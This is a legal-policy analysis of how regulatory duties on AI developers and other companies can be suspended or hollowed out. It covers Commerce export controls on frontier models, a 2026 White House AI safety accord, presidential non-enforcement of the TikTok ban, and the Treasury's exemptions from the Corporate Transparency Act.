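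It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user gets answers but never receives the weights or the source code. As Mayer Brown noted, BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

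Commerce could answer, as Rozenshtein suggested, that some of a model's outputs could be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. It could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers and so extracts some of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay found neither argument convincing, because the letter restricted the models rather than particular outputs, and BIS does not normally treat the possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The essay's doubts carry more weight because it dealt with the letter's actual text.

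No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. Similar suits would face another obstacle because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

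The order was withdrawn as informally as it was issued. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he announced that BIS had reassessed the risks and withdrawn all the controls, and access began to return the next day. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the first letter and had not needed to.

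The statute gave Commerce the power to act, but the duty lasted only as long as officials chose to keep it. It was no more durable than Biden's reporting requirement, though it was much more forceful while in effect. Commerce can still use this power against another model, and no judge has rejected its reading of the statute.

The episode also led Anthropic to add filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks but interrupted some ordinary coding work. The company promised to give the government access to models and safeguards before release, and to share information about jailbreaks and misuse. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was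 unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

On 26 June, while most of the restrictions were still in place, another company said it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Joining the August framework is legally voluntary, but a company deciding whether to join now knows that the government may be able to stop its sales with a letter.

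In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that if the federal government wanted to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to set standards and a procedure. Such a statute would restrain officials from acting arbitrarily and could also stop them from dropping a justified restriction for political reasons.

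### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence returned to promises. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

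Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord did not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

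CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the administration met the six companies again on 3 December and announced some dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. These dates make the accord easier to check, for example by seeing whether each company has an auditor on 1 January. The administration announced no penalty for missing them.

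Biden had obtained similar commitments from companies in July and September 2023. The first group agreed to have outsiders test their models before release, and said the commitments should last until regulations covered the same issues. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not cancel the commitments, because they came from the companies, not from the order. But Trump had no duty to check whether the companies kept them.

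### Can a promise become a standard of reasonable care?

In June the law firm McDermott warned clients that the voluntary frameworks under Executive Order 14409 might become a standard of care. Arnold & Porter has since raised the same possibility for the accord.

A person suing for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused an injury. Courts often look at industry practice to decide what was reasonable. If all six signatories hire outside auditors and one then stops, an injured person could use the other five companies' practice as evidence against it, even if it had formally left the accord. This is the strongest reason to think the promises could outlast a change of company policy, because no company controls what its competitors do.

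Courts can also require more care than an industry customarily takes. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could therefore decide that a reasonable developer would have its safeguards audited, even if every signatory had stopped doing so.

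The accord is weak evidence of such a standard so far. Courts look for an established practice, and on 3 December the companies were still setting dates for hiring auditors. The wording is also too general to settle many cases. A company could hire an auditor for a brief check of its paperwork and say it had kept its promise, and the accord would not help a judge decide whether the check was thorough enough. The minimum standards due in January could supply some of that detail if the companies publish them. The August framework would be even harder to use, because an injured person cannot easily compare a developer's conduct with a document the government keeps private.

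Negligence law also has limits that better wording would not remove. It generally applies only after someone has suffered harm, and in many states it does not cover purely financial losses. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it injured no one and so does not support a strong claim. Even a successful claim would not re-create the duty that Biden's order imposed, because an award of damages does not require every developer to report regularly to the government. State courts would develop the standard case by case, and Congress could preempt such claims.

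Crowell & Moring cautions that the joint approach could raise antitrust concerns because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A company worried about such suits might prefer to set its own standards, which would make a common industry practice harder to prove.

Federal regulators could act sooner than the courts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Officials of the administration that chose self-policing, or of a later one with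 different priorities, would decide whether to bring a deception case over a broken promise.

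## Can a president suspend a duty that Congress enacted?

Biden's reporting duty would have been safer in a statute, because a president cannot lawfully repeal or suspend an Act of Congress. But he can decline to enforce one, and courts rarely stop him. The video app TikTok stayed available in the United States for a year after a federal ban took effect, because President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it.

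### What the Constitution forbids

The Take Care Clause in Article II of the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", including laws the president dislikes. *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, a critique of the December 2025 order on state AI laws by the think tank Center for American Progress, cites this duty in arguing that a president cannot negate a federal law by executive order.

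In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the president's duty to execute the laws implies "a power to forbid their execution". Congress had told the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to credit a group of mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury official found they were owed. Kendall credited only part of it. His side argued that he answered to the president alone, since the president was responsible for executing the laws. The Court disagreed, and Kendall had to credit the rest. Courts can order an official to perform a "ministerial" task like crediting a fixed sum, which requires no judgement, but they are much less willing to dictate decisions that call for judgement, such as whether to prosecute.

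In *Youngstown* (1952), the steel case, the Court dealt with a president who acted without a statute. Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 and decided against it. By six votes to three, the Court held the seizure unlawful. Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's separate one, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

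- When Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances.
- When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power over the matter that Congress cannot limit.

An order to disregard a statutory duty falls in the last category. Presidents seldom win cases in that category, though one won *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which concerned the power to recognise foreign governments.

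In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a 1996 law that let the president sign a bill and then cancel individual spending items or certain tax benefits in it. The Court reasoned that cancelling part of a statute amends it, which only another statute can do. Congress therefore could not authorise a president to delete a reporting duty from an AI statute. It could still let him postpone the duty under conditions set out in the statute, as it did in the TikTok law.

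### Why courts rarely order enforcement

None of these cases required a president to prosecute anyone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use the agency had never approved. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. An agency has to weigh the strength of a case, the chance of winning and other uses for its staff, and it generally knows more about these matters than a court does. Courts may still review a refusal if Congress has set guidelines for enforcement. The Court did not decide whether the presumption would also cover a general policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities.

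*United States v. Texas* (2023) made it harder to bring such a case. The Biden administration had told immigration officers to concentrate on suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently crossed the border. Texas and Louisiana sued, citing statutes under which officials "shall" arrest certain other noncitizens. The Court ruled eight to one that the states lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury before a federal court will hear the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied on an established rule that nobody has a legally protected interest in the government's prosecution of someone else. He suggested that the answer might differ if the executive wholly abandoned its enforcement duties, or if Congress had authorised a particular group to sue. Otherwise, he wrote, Congress had its own remedies, including oversight and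 control of funding.

### Discretion or suspension?

Supporters of broad discretion argue that the government can never pursue every violation. Kavanaugh noted that recent administrations had lacked the resources to arrest everyone covered by the immigration statutes. Somebody must choose which violations to pursue, and voters can remove a president, but not a judge, whose choices they dislike. Discretion also spares people from prosecution under laws that are outdated or too harsh in a particular case.

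Opponents of blanket non-enforcement cite the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which declared it illegal to suspend laws without Parliament's consent. It followed the overthrow of King James II, who had suspended laws against religious dissenters. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, the state delegations unanimously rejected a proposal to let the president suspend acts of the legislature for a time. The convention gave the president only a veto, which Congress can override. A president who can end a law by refusing to enforce it has a stronger power than the veto, since Congress cannot override the refusal and he can use it against laws his predecessors signed.

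The resource argument is convincing when officials choose which cases to pursue, because everyone subject to the law still has some reason to obey it. It is much weaker when a president announces in advance that nobody will face a penalty, and weaker still when only a few large companies are breaking the law and doing so openly, as happened with TikTok.

### The TikTok ban

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. Its text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024). Starting 19 January 2025, the act barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States, and internet hosting companies from supporting it, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had sold the American business. A qualifying sale had to bring ByteDance's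 stake below 20 percent and end any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American business, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The president would determine whether a sale met these conditions.

Congress tried to limit delay by letting the president extend the deadline only once, by up to 90 days, and only if he certified to Congress that the parties had identified a buyer or other path to a sale, made significant progress and signed binding agreements. Under the law, the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall pursue enforcement" on finding one.

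The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. TikTok had argued that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but the Court accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on the app's American users. The case did not concern a president's power to delay enforcement.

TikTok shut itself down in the United States late on 18 January. Service resumed about fourteen hours later, after Trump signalled that he would delay enforcement, according to *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans* (Turvy and Scharlach, 2026). Trump was still president-elect and had no power over the Justice Department. Biden, who did, had said he would leave enforcement to Trump. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Oracle and Akamai, which supplied the infrastructure, also cut it off but restored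 service within hours.

On his first day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14166, *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (Federal Register, 2025). He ordered the attorney general to suspend enforcement of the act and to tell the companies in writing that there had been "no violation of the statute", according to a summary by Lawfare, a legal analysis site. He later signed four more orders.

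| Signed | Executive order | Enforcement suspended until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 14166 | 5 April 2025 | 75 days |
| 4 April 2025 | 14258 | 19 June 2025 | 75 days |
| 19 June 2025 | 14310 | 17 September 2025 | 90 days |
| 16 September 2025 | 14350 | 16 December 2025 | 90 days |
| 25 September 2025 | 14352 | 23 January 2026 | 120 days |

The second order, *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (White House, 2025), told the department to "take no action" against any entity for breaking the Act, and the fourth, *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (White House, 2025), repeated the instruction. None of the orders used the extension that Congress had allowed, which would have expired by 19 April 2025. Rozenshtein (2025) writes in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* that Trump probably avoided that extension because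 he would have had to certify binding agreements that did not exist.

### The attorney general's letters

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until February 2025, when they had written assurances from the Justice Department. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent companies further letters on 5 April. Lawfare reported that these letters became public through a freedom of information request, and their text is in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). In each letter, Bondi cited Trump's finding that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his duties in national security and foreign affairs. She concluded that the Act was "properly read not to infringe" on his powers in those areas, and that the company had therefore committed no violation.

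In Jackson's terms, Bondi claimed a power that Congress could not limit, but she presented it as an interpretation of the statute. Her reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because Congress would have had no reason to set strict conditions for a single 90-day delay if the ban never applied when a president thought it would harm foreign policy.

Bondi told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period up to 19 June. Her letters of the same date to Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty, Fastly, Microsoft and T-Mobile did not include that release. In all of the letters, she wrote that the department would defend its exclusive right to enforce the Act, if necessary by intervening in lawsuits brought by others.

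Legal experts told the journalist Charlie Savage that Trump was in effect claiming a constitutional power to immunise private parties who break the law. Savage contrasted the letters with the Obama administration's policy of deferring some immigrants' deportation. Obama's officials said they could revoke the deferrals, and they did not claim that the immigrants' presence had become lawful.

### How the ban ended

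Trump determined in his last order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, that a proposed sale met the Act's test. The U.S. and Chinese governments had approved the deal by 22 January 2026, the day before the final suspension ran out, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal with China to avoid U.S. ban* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new American company. It also reportedly kept the recommendation algorithm and licensed it to that company. This arrangement prompted lawmakers from both parties to question whether the deal complied with the Act.

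In March two software engineers who held shares in the parent companies of Google and Facebook challenged the extensions and the sale in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that the deal had harmed them by helping a competitor, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). They also claimed that Bondi had failed to carry out investigations the Act required, as Fox Business reported in *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026). In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they asked to add a former TikTok employee who alleged that the American business still had deep operational ties to ByteDance.

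The government replied that none of the petitioners had standing. It argued that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses, and that the employee lost his job because of a third party's decision. It also argued that the suit was filed too late, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026). The Act allows only 90 days to challenge an official action. The government counted from Trump's order of 25 September 2025, 161 days before the suit, while the petitioners counted from the completion of the sale, 42 days before the suit. The docket showed no ruling on these arguments by mid-November 2026. If the government wins on timing, the court may never decide whether a year of non-enforcement was lawful.

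The administration has since read another TikTok law narrowly. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that a 2022 ban on the app on government devices no longer covered its American version, saying the new version lacked the ownership features that had worried Congress (Solmaz, 2026, *Justice Department says current US version of TikTok exempt*).

### What the companies risked

The maximum penalty under the Act is $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of a company's violation. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States. For a hosting company that kept the app running for all of them, the calculation is:

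170,000,000 users × $5,000 = $850 billion

An app store's potential penalty grows more slowly because the store is responsible only for new downloads and updates, and most users already had the app. If 10 million people downloaded or updated TikTok through one store, the maximum penalty would be $50 billion. A court could impose a far smaller penalty, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably require it to do so.

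Even so, a company that saw a 1 percent chance of paying the full $850 billion would face an expected cost of $8.5 billion. The statutory penalty still did not make Oracle and Akamai comply. They restored service after Trump, then the incoming president, had promised not to collect it, but before he had any authority to protect them. They may have thought enforcement extremely unlikely, or assumed that any real penalty would be a small fraction of the maximum.

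### Why a breach can outlast a presidency

The Act does not set a deadline for collecting penalties, so a general federal statute gives the government five years from the date of the violation to sue for a civil penalty. Because a presidential term lasts four years, the government can still sue over a violation from the first day of a term for about a year after the term ends, and over one from the last day for five years.

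Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. His successor could sue over TikTok services provided on 19 January 2025 until about 19 January 2030, and over those provided in January 2026 until January 2031. The sale would not excuse these violations, because a qualifying sale after the deadline ends the ban only from then on. But if the successor continued the policy for a full four-year term, every claim would expire. The threat of later enforcement is therefore greatest when a new president disagrees with the previous one about the law, and companies cannot know in advance whether that will happen.

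### Could the letters block a later case?

A company sued in 2029 would cite its letter in its defence. Courts sometimes protect people who broke the law because an official told them their conduct was legal. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), for example, the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission told them they had a right to refuse. Rozenshtein, drawing on research by the legal scholar Zachary Price, explained that courts apply this defence narrowly. An official's assurance that conduct is lawful may support it, but a promise not to prosecute usually does not.

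The company's reliance on the assurance must also have been reasonable. Writing the day after Trump's first order, Rozenshtein, who now works at Anthropic, doubted that the companies could show this. They had expert lawyers and had shown that they understood the law by cutting TikTok off. The order also stated that it created no enforceable rights. Bondi's letters improved their position somewhat, because the official responsible for enforcing the Act told each company by name that it had done nothing illegal. Apple and Google can also argue that they waited for written assurances before restoring the app, though their earlier compliance still suggests that they knew what the Act required.

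Bondi based the release of claims on her power to control and settle the government's lawsuits. Attorneys general routinely settle claims over past conduct, so the release is strongest for the weeks before each letter and weaker for the weeks after, when it gave companies advance permission to break the law. A federal appeals court held in *Executive Business Media v. Department of Defense* (1993) that the attorney general's settlement power "stops at the walls of illegality". The release also did not arise from a lawsuit, and neither company appears to have given anything up in exchange.

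A later administration could therefore probably bring a case, and the companies without a release would be easier targets than Apple or Google. The letters might still persuade a judge to reduce the penalty sharply. The uncertainty also gives the current administration leverage, because it could threaten to withdraw its protection from a company that falls out of favour, giving that company a more urgent reason to please officials than to obey the Act.

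### The pause in bribery enforcement

Three weeks after the first TikTok order, Trump restricted enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which makes it a crime for American companies, among others, to bribe foreign officials to win business. In Executive Order 14209 of 10 February 2025, he told the attorney general not to open new investigations or cases for 180 days unless she approved an exception. He also told her to review existing cases and write new guidelines, because he believed past enforcement had put American companies at a disadvantage abroad.

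The Justice Department issued the guidelines on 9 June, about four months later. Prosecutors were to prioritize bribery that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or caused identifiable American companies to lose business. They also needed a senior official's approval to open a new investigation.

This pause was closer to ordinary discretion than the TikTok orders were. Trump allowed exceptions, and he did not declare bribery lawful or order the department to release anyone from liability. Prosecutors have five years to charge most federal crimes, so a company that paid a bribe during the pause could still face charges under the next president. The attorney general also shares enforcement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bring civil cases under the Act against listed companies. California's attorney general warned in April 2025 that foreign bribery could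 still violate the state's unfair competition law.

The guidelines may still have a more lasting effect than the pause. An administration that sets narrow priorities can drop most kinds of cases while prosecuting a few, and under *Heckler* and *Texas* a court would have little basis to object.

### What this means for a federal AI reporting law

Suppose Congress required frontier developers to report serious incidents and made the Justice Department the only enforcer. A president who opposed the law could order the department to bring no cases, as happened with TikTok, or could issue guidelines modeled on those for bribery cases, telling it to pursue only incidents linked to hostile foreign governments. The second order would be easier to defend in court because it resembles setting enforcement priorities. Scarce resources would be a weak justification for either order, because checking that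 each company had filed its reports would take little work if the law covered about as few companies as the rule Commerce proposed in 2024.

Mandatory language would help less than its drafters might hope. Under the TikTok law, the attorney general "shall" investigate and enforce, but that wording has not yet led to a court order against her. Larger fines would not solve the problem either if companies thought nobody would collect them. Giving another agency or the states power to enforce the duty, or private parties a right to sue, would help more. Even then, officials could try to narrow the duty itself by regulation, as the Treasury did with the Corporate Transparency Act.

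An AI reporting duty would also be more vulnerable than the TikTok ban in one respect, because a developer that fails to report an incident may be the only party that knows it happened, whereas anyone with a phone could see that TikTok was still available. Under *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the five-year period for civil penalties starts when the violation occurs, even if the government discovers it later. A developer that failed to report an incident in the first year of a hostile administration would need to hide it for only about a year after that president left. Congress could close this gap by extending the period or starting it when the government learns of the incident.

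A longer period would preserve the government's right to a penalty, but officials need an incident report while they can still warn other developers or contain the damage. If a company files one four years late because a new president has resumed enforcement, the model involved will probably be long out of use.

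## Can an agency shrink a statutory duty by regulation?

A company that ignores a duty because officials have stopped enforcing it may still be sued later. A regulation that exempts the company protects it much better, because it has no duty to breach while the exemption lasts. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted by regulation nearly every company covered by the Corporate Transparency Act, a disclosure statute that Congress had passed four years earlier and has not repealed.

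### What Congress leaves to agencies

Congress often lets an agency fill in the details of a statutory duty by setting the size threshold, exempting some companies, designing the reporting form and choosing the filing dates. This is useful because a threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, may cover too many companies once computing gets cheaper, and an agency can usually change a number faster than Congress can. But the agency can use the same power to raise the threshold until only two or three companies have to report, cut the form to a few questions or keep postponing the deadline.

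The president appoints the heads of federal agencies, so a new administration can use these powers without asking Congress. How far it can go depends on the statute's wording. An agency cannot change a threshold that the statute fixes as a number, but it has wide discretion if the statute tells it to set an "appropriate" one. California's legislature avoided this risk in SB 53 by keeping for itself the power to change the definition of a large developer, so no official can extend the law to a new kind of developer either.

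### The procedure for changing a regulation

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make, amend or repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them and explain its final decision. This process, called notice and comment, often takes a year or more.

The procedure is slightly easier when an agency is removing a duty. A new regulation normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, but one that grants an exemption or relieves a restriction can take effect immediately.

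An agency can skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The exception suits emergencies, such as a newly discovered defect in aircraft, and courts have generally read it narrowly. In an April 2025 memorandum, Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations that they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions.

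An agency must also give adequate reasons, and the Supreme Court has explained in three cases what that means for a change of policy. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because officials had concluded that manufacturers would install belts that drivers could detach. The Court accepted that this might be a reason to drop the belts, but the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court held that a repeal needs the same kind of reasoned explanation as a new rule. Four justices added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again.

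In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain the change in more detail if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict earlier ones, or if people rely heavily on the old policy.

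The Court applied these principles in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The first Trump administration had tried to end Obama's policy of deferring some immigrants' deportation. All parties agreed it had the power to do so. But the Court found that officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and benefits that came with it, or how much people had relied on the policy. The Court also refused to consider reasons the department gave only later.

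None of these decisions protects a duty permanently, because the agency can try again with better reasons. They mainly delay the change, which can keep a duty in place until a new administration takes office. The Trump administration announced the end of DACA, the policy deferring deportation, in September 2017, and it was still in place when Biden took office in January 2021.

### When independent judges help a duty, and when they hurt it

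For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* protects a duty that Congress has stated clearly. Suppose a federal statute required developers to report any "serious safety incident", and a new administration defined the term to cover only incidents that killed someone. Under *Chevron*, a court might have upheld that definition as one reasonable reading among several. Now it has to decide whether the definition is the best reading. The Supreme Court also said that an agency's interpretation deserves more respect if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since,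 which counts against a new administration that changes it.

The same decision weakens duties that agencies base on broad readings of older statutes. A federal judge in eastern Texas struck down a Treasury rule that required reports on certain home sales to companies and trusts, because he read the Bank Secrecy Act as not authorizing it. Two other federal judges had upheld the same rule, according to Best Law Firms' *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule*, so the law may remain unclear until higher courts settle the question. Critics of Biden's reporting duty made a similar argument about the Defense Production Act.

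An agency can also use *Loper Bright* to argue that it never had the power to regulate. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for motor vehicles. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains that the EPA relied partly on *Loper Bright* to claim that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to set vehicle standards to address climate change. If the courts agree, the repeal will be much harder to reverse than an ordinary change of policy. Under *Chevron*, a later administration could often return to an earlier administration's reading of an ambiguous statute, but under *Loper Bright* a statute has one best meaning, so only Congress could restore the power.

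*Loper Bright* offers less protection where Congress has expressly given an agency discretion. The Court said that judges should then identify the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has reasoned properly within them. If a statute let an agency exempt "any class" of developers, the agency could therefore use that clause to narrow a duty, even if the rest of the statute were clear.

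### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel a regulation more easily than it can pass other laws. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send Congress their new rules, and for a limited period a simple majority in each chamber can pass a resolution disapproving one, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate. The president can veto the resolution, but if he signs it, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute authorises it.

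Because the president can veto a disapproval, Congress mostly uses this power just after a change of administration, against rules the previous president's agencies finished near the end of his term. If an agency submits a rule during roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session, the next session gets a new period to disapprove it. In early 2025, this allowed Congress to disapprove rules submitted since about August 2024.

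Congress passed a joint resolution cancelling the EPA's regulation of 18 November 2024 on the Waste Emissions Charge, a fee for excess methane from oil and gas facilities. The resolution did not cancel the fee itself, which Congress had created by statute in 2022 and later postponed until 2034.

If the Commerce Department had finished its 2024 reporting rule for AI developers before Biden left office, the rule would have fallen within the same period. Congress could then have disapproved it, which would have barred a later administration from issuing a similar rule. Finishing the rule, rather than abandoning it, could therefore have made the duty harder to impose later. The Act does not define "substantially the same", so it is unclear how different a new rule would have to be, and a cautious agency might avoid the subject altogether.

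Congress can use the same Act against a regulation that weakens a duty. If the period were still open, the incoming Democratic majorities could pass a resolution against a new exemption, but Trump could veto it.

### How the Treasury emptied the Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act is the closest precedent for a federal reporting duty on AI developers. Congress passed it on 1 January 2021, in the same defence act that contains the federal definition of artificial intelligence. Criminals often hide money in shell companies, which have few or no real operations, and most states did not ask new companies who owned them. The Act requires companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who their beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them.

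Congress listed 23 kinds of exempt organisation and gave the treasury secretary power to add others. He can exempt "any entity or class of entities" only if he determines that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to agencies fighting money laundering, terrorist financing and other crimes. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must also agree in writing. All three serve in the president's cabinet, so requiring their agreement does little to restrain a president who wants the exemption.

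FinCEN published its main regulation in September 2022, and the duty began on 1 January 2024. Most existing companies had a year to file. Weeks before the deadline, a federal court in Texas suspended the Act nationwide, and a second order followed in January 2025. By 18 February both orders were on hold, and FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March.

On 2 March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against US citizens or domestic companies. On 26 March it followed with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), removed domestic companies from the definition of a "reporting company". Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report, but not about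 any American owners. The Treasury had taken three years to bring the reporting duty into force, and it formally exempted domestic companies 24 days after announcing that it would not enforce the Act against them.

The interim rule covered far fewer companies. In 2022, FinCEN had expected about 32.6 million companies to report in the first year. Under the interim rule, it expected an average of 11,667 a year over the following three years.

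#### FinCEN's reasons

FinCEN claimed good cause for skipping prior comment because it could not have completed the process before the 21 March deadline. It also argued that comments were unnecessary for a rule that imposed no new burdens, and that quick action would end public confusion about the dates.

The first reason is weak because FinCEN had chosen that deadline itself. By its own account, it could have given most companies until 1 January 2026, which would have left more than nine months for comments. The second reason would excuse an agency from consulting the public whenever it removed a duty, even though the people who benefit from a duty may have as much to say as those who bear it. FinCEN also supported its case by promising to issue a final rule by the end of 2025, but it missed that date by more than seven months.

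FinCEN's reasons for the exemption were mainly about cost. It had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on their first reports, and it now expected the change to save about $9 billion a year. It also argued that most of the companies were small and law-abiding, and that banks would continue to ask corporate customers about their owners. These are legitimate considerations, and FinCEN acknowledged that it was changing its position.

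But however expensive reporting is, the Act allows an exemption only if the secretary finds that the reports would not be highly useful. In 2022, the Treasury had identified the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness in its defences against money laundering. FinCEN conceded that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost information. Under *Fox*, an agency that contradicts its earlier findings must give a more detailed explanation than FinCEN did.

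#### The final rule and the lawsuits

The U.S. Department of the Treasury issued the final rule on 11 August 2026, and it took effect three days later. In the department's announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule a victory for small businesses and promised that it would not compromise national security. The department also said it would delete the information it had already collected about Americans.

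Critics dispute the claim about security. According to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, the Government Accountability Office found the exemption broad enough to warrant action on the risks from domestic shell companies. The head of the National District Attorneys Association said FinCEN had made it much harder for prosecutors to trace the people behind these companies.

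Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October in a federal court in Oregon. They argue that Congress did not authorise FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9 percent of the companies that would otherwise report (National Law Review, *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*). They also say FinCEN gave conclusory reasons and did not properly explain why it departed from its earlier findings. In November, county attorneys from Arizona and Minnesota told a federal court in Washington that the exemption was plainly illegal (Pinner, 2026, *Corporate Transparency Unwind Is Illegal, County Attys Say*).

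The Treasury's best argument is the text of the exemption clause. Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* quotes the Treasury's position that the Act "expressly gives the Secretary broad authority to exempt entities" under specified circumstances. The clause sets no maximum size for an exempt class, and the secretary made the findings and obtained the agreement it requires. A judge might therefore see the exemption as a choice that Congress left to the Treasury.

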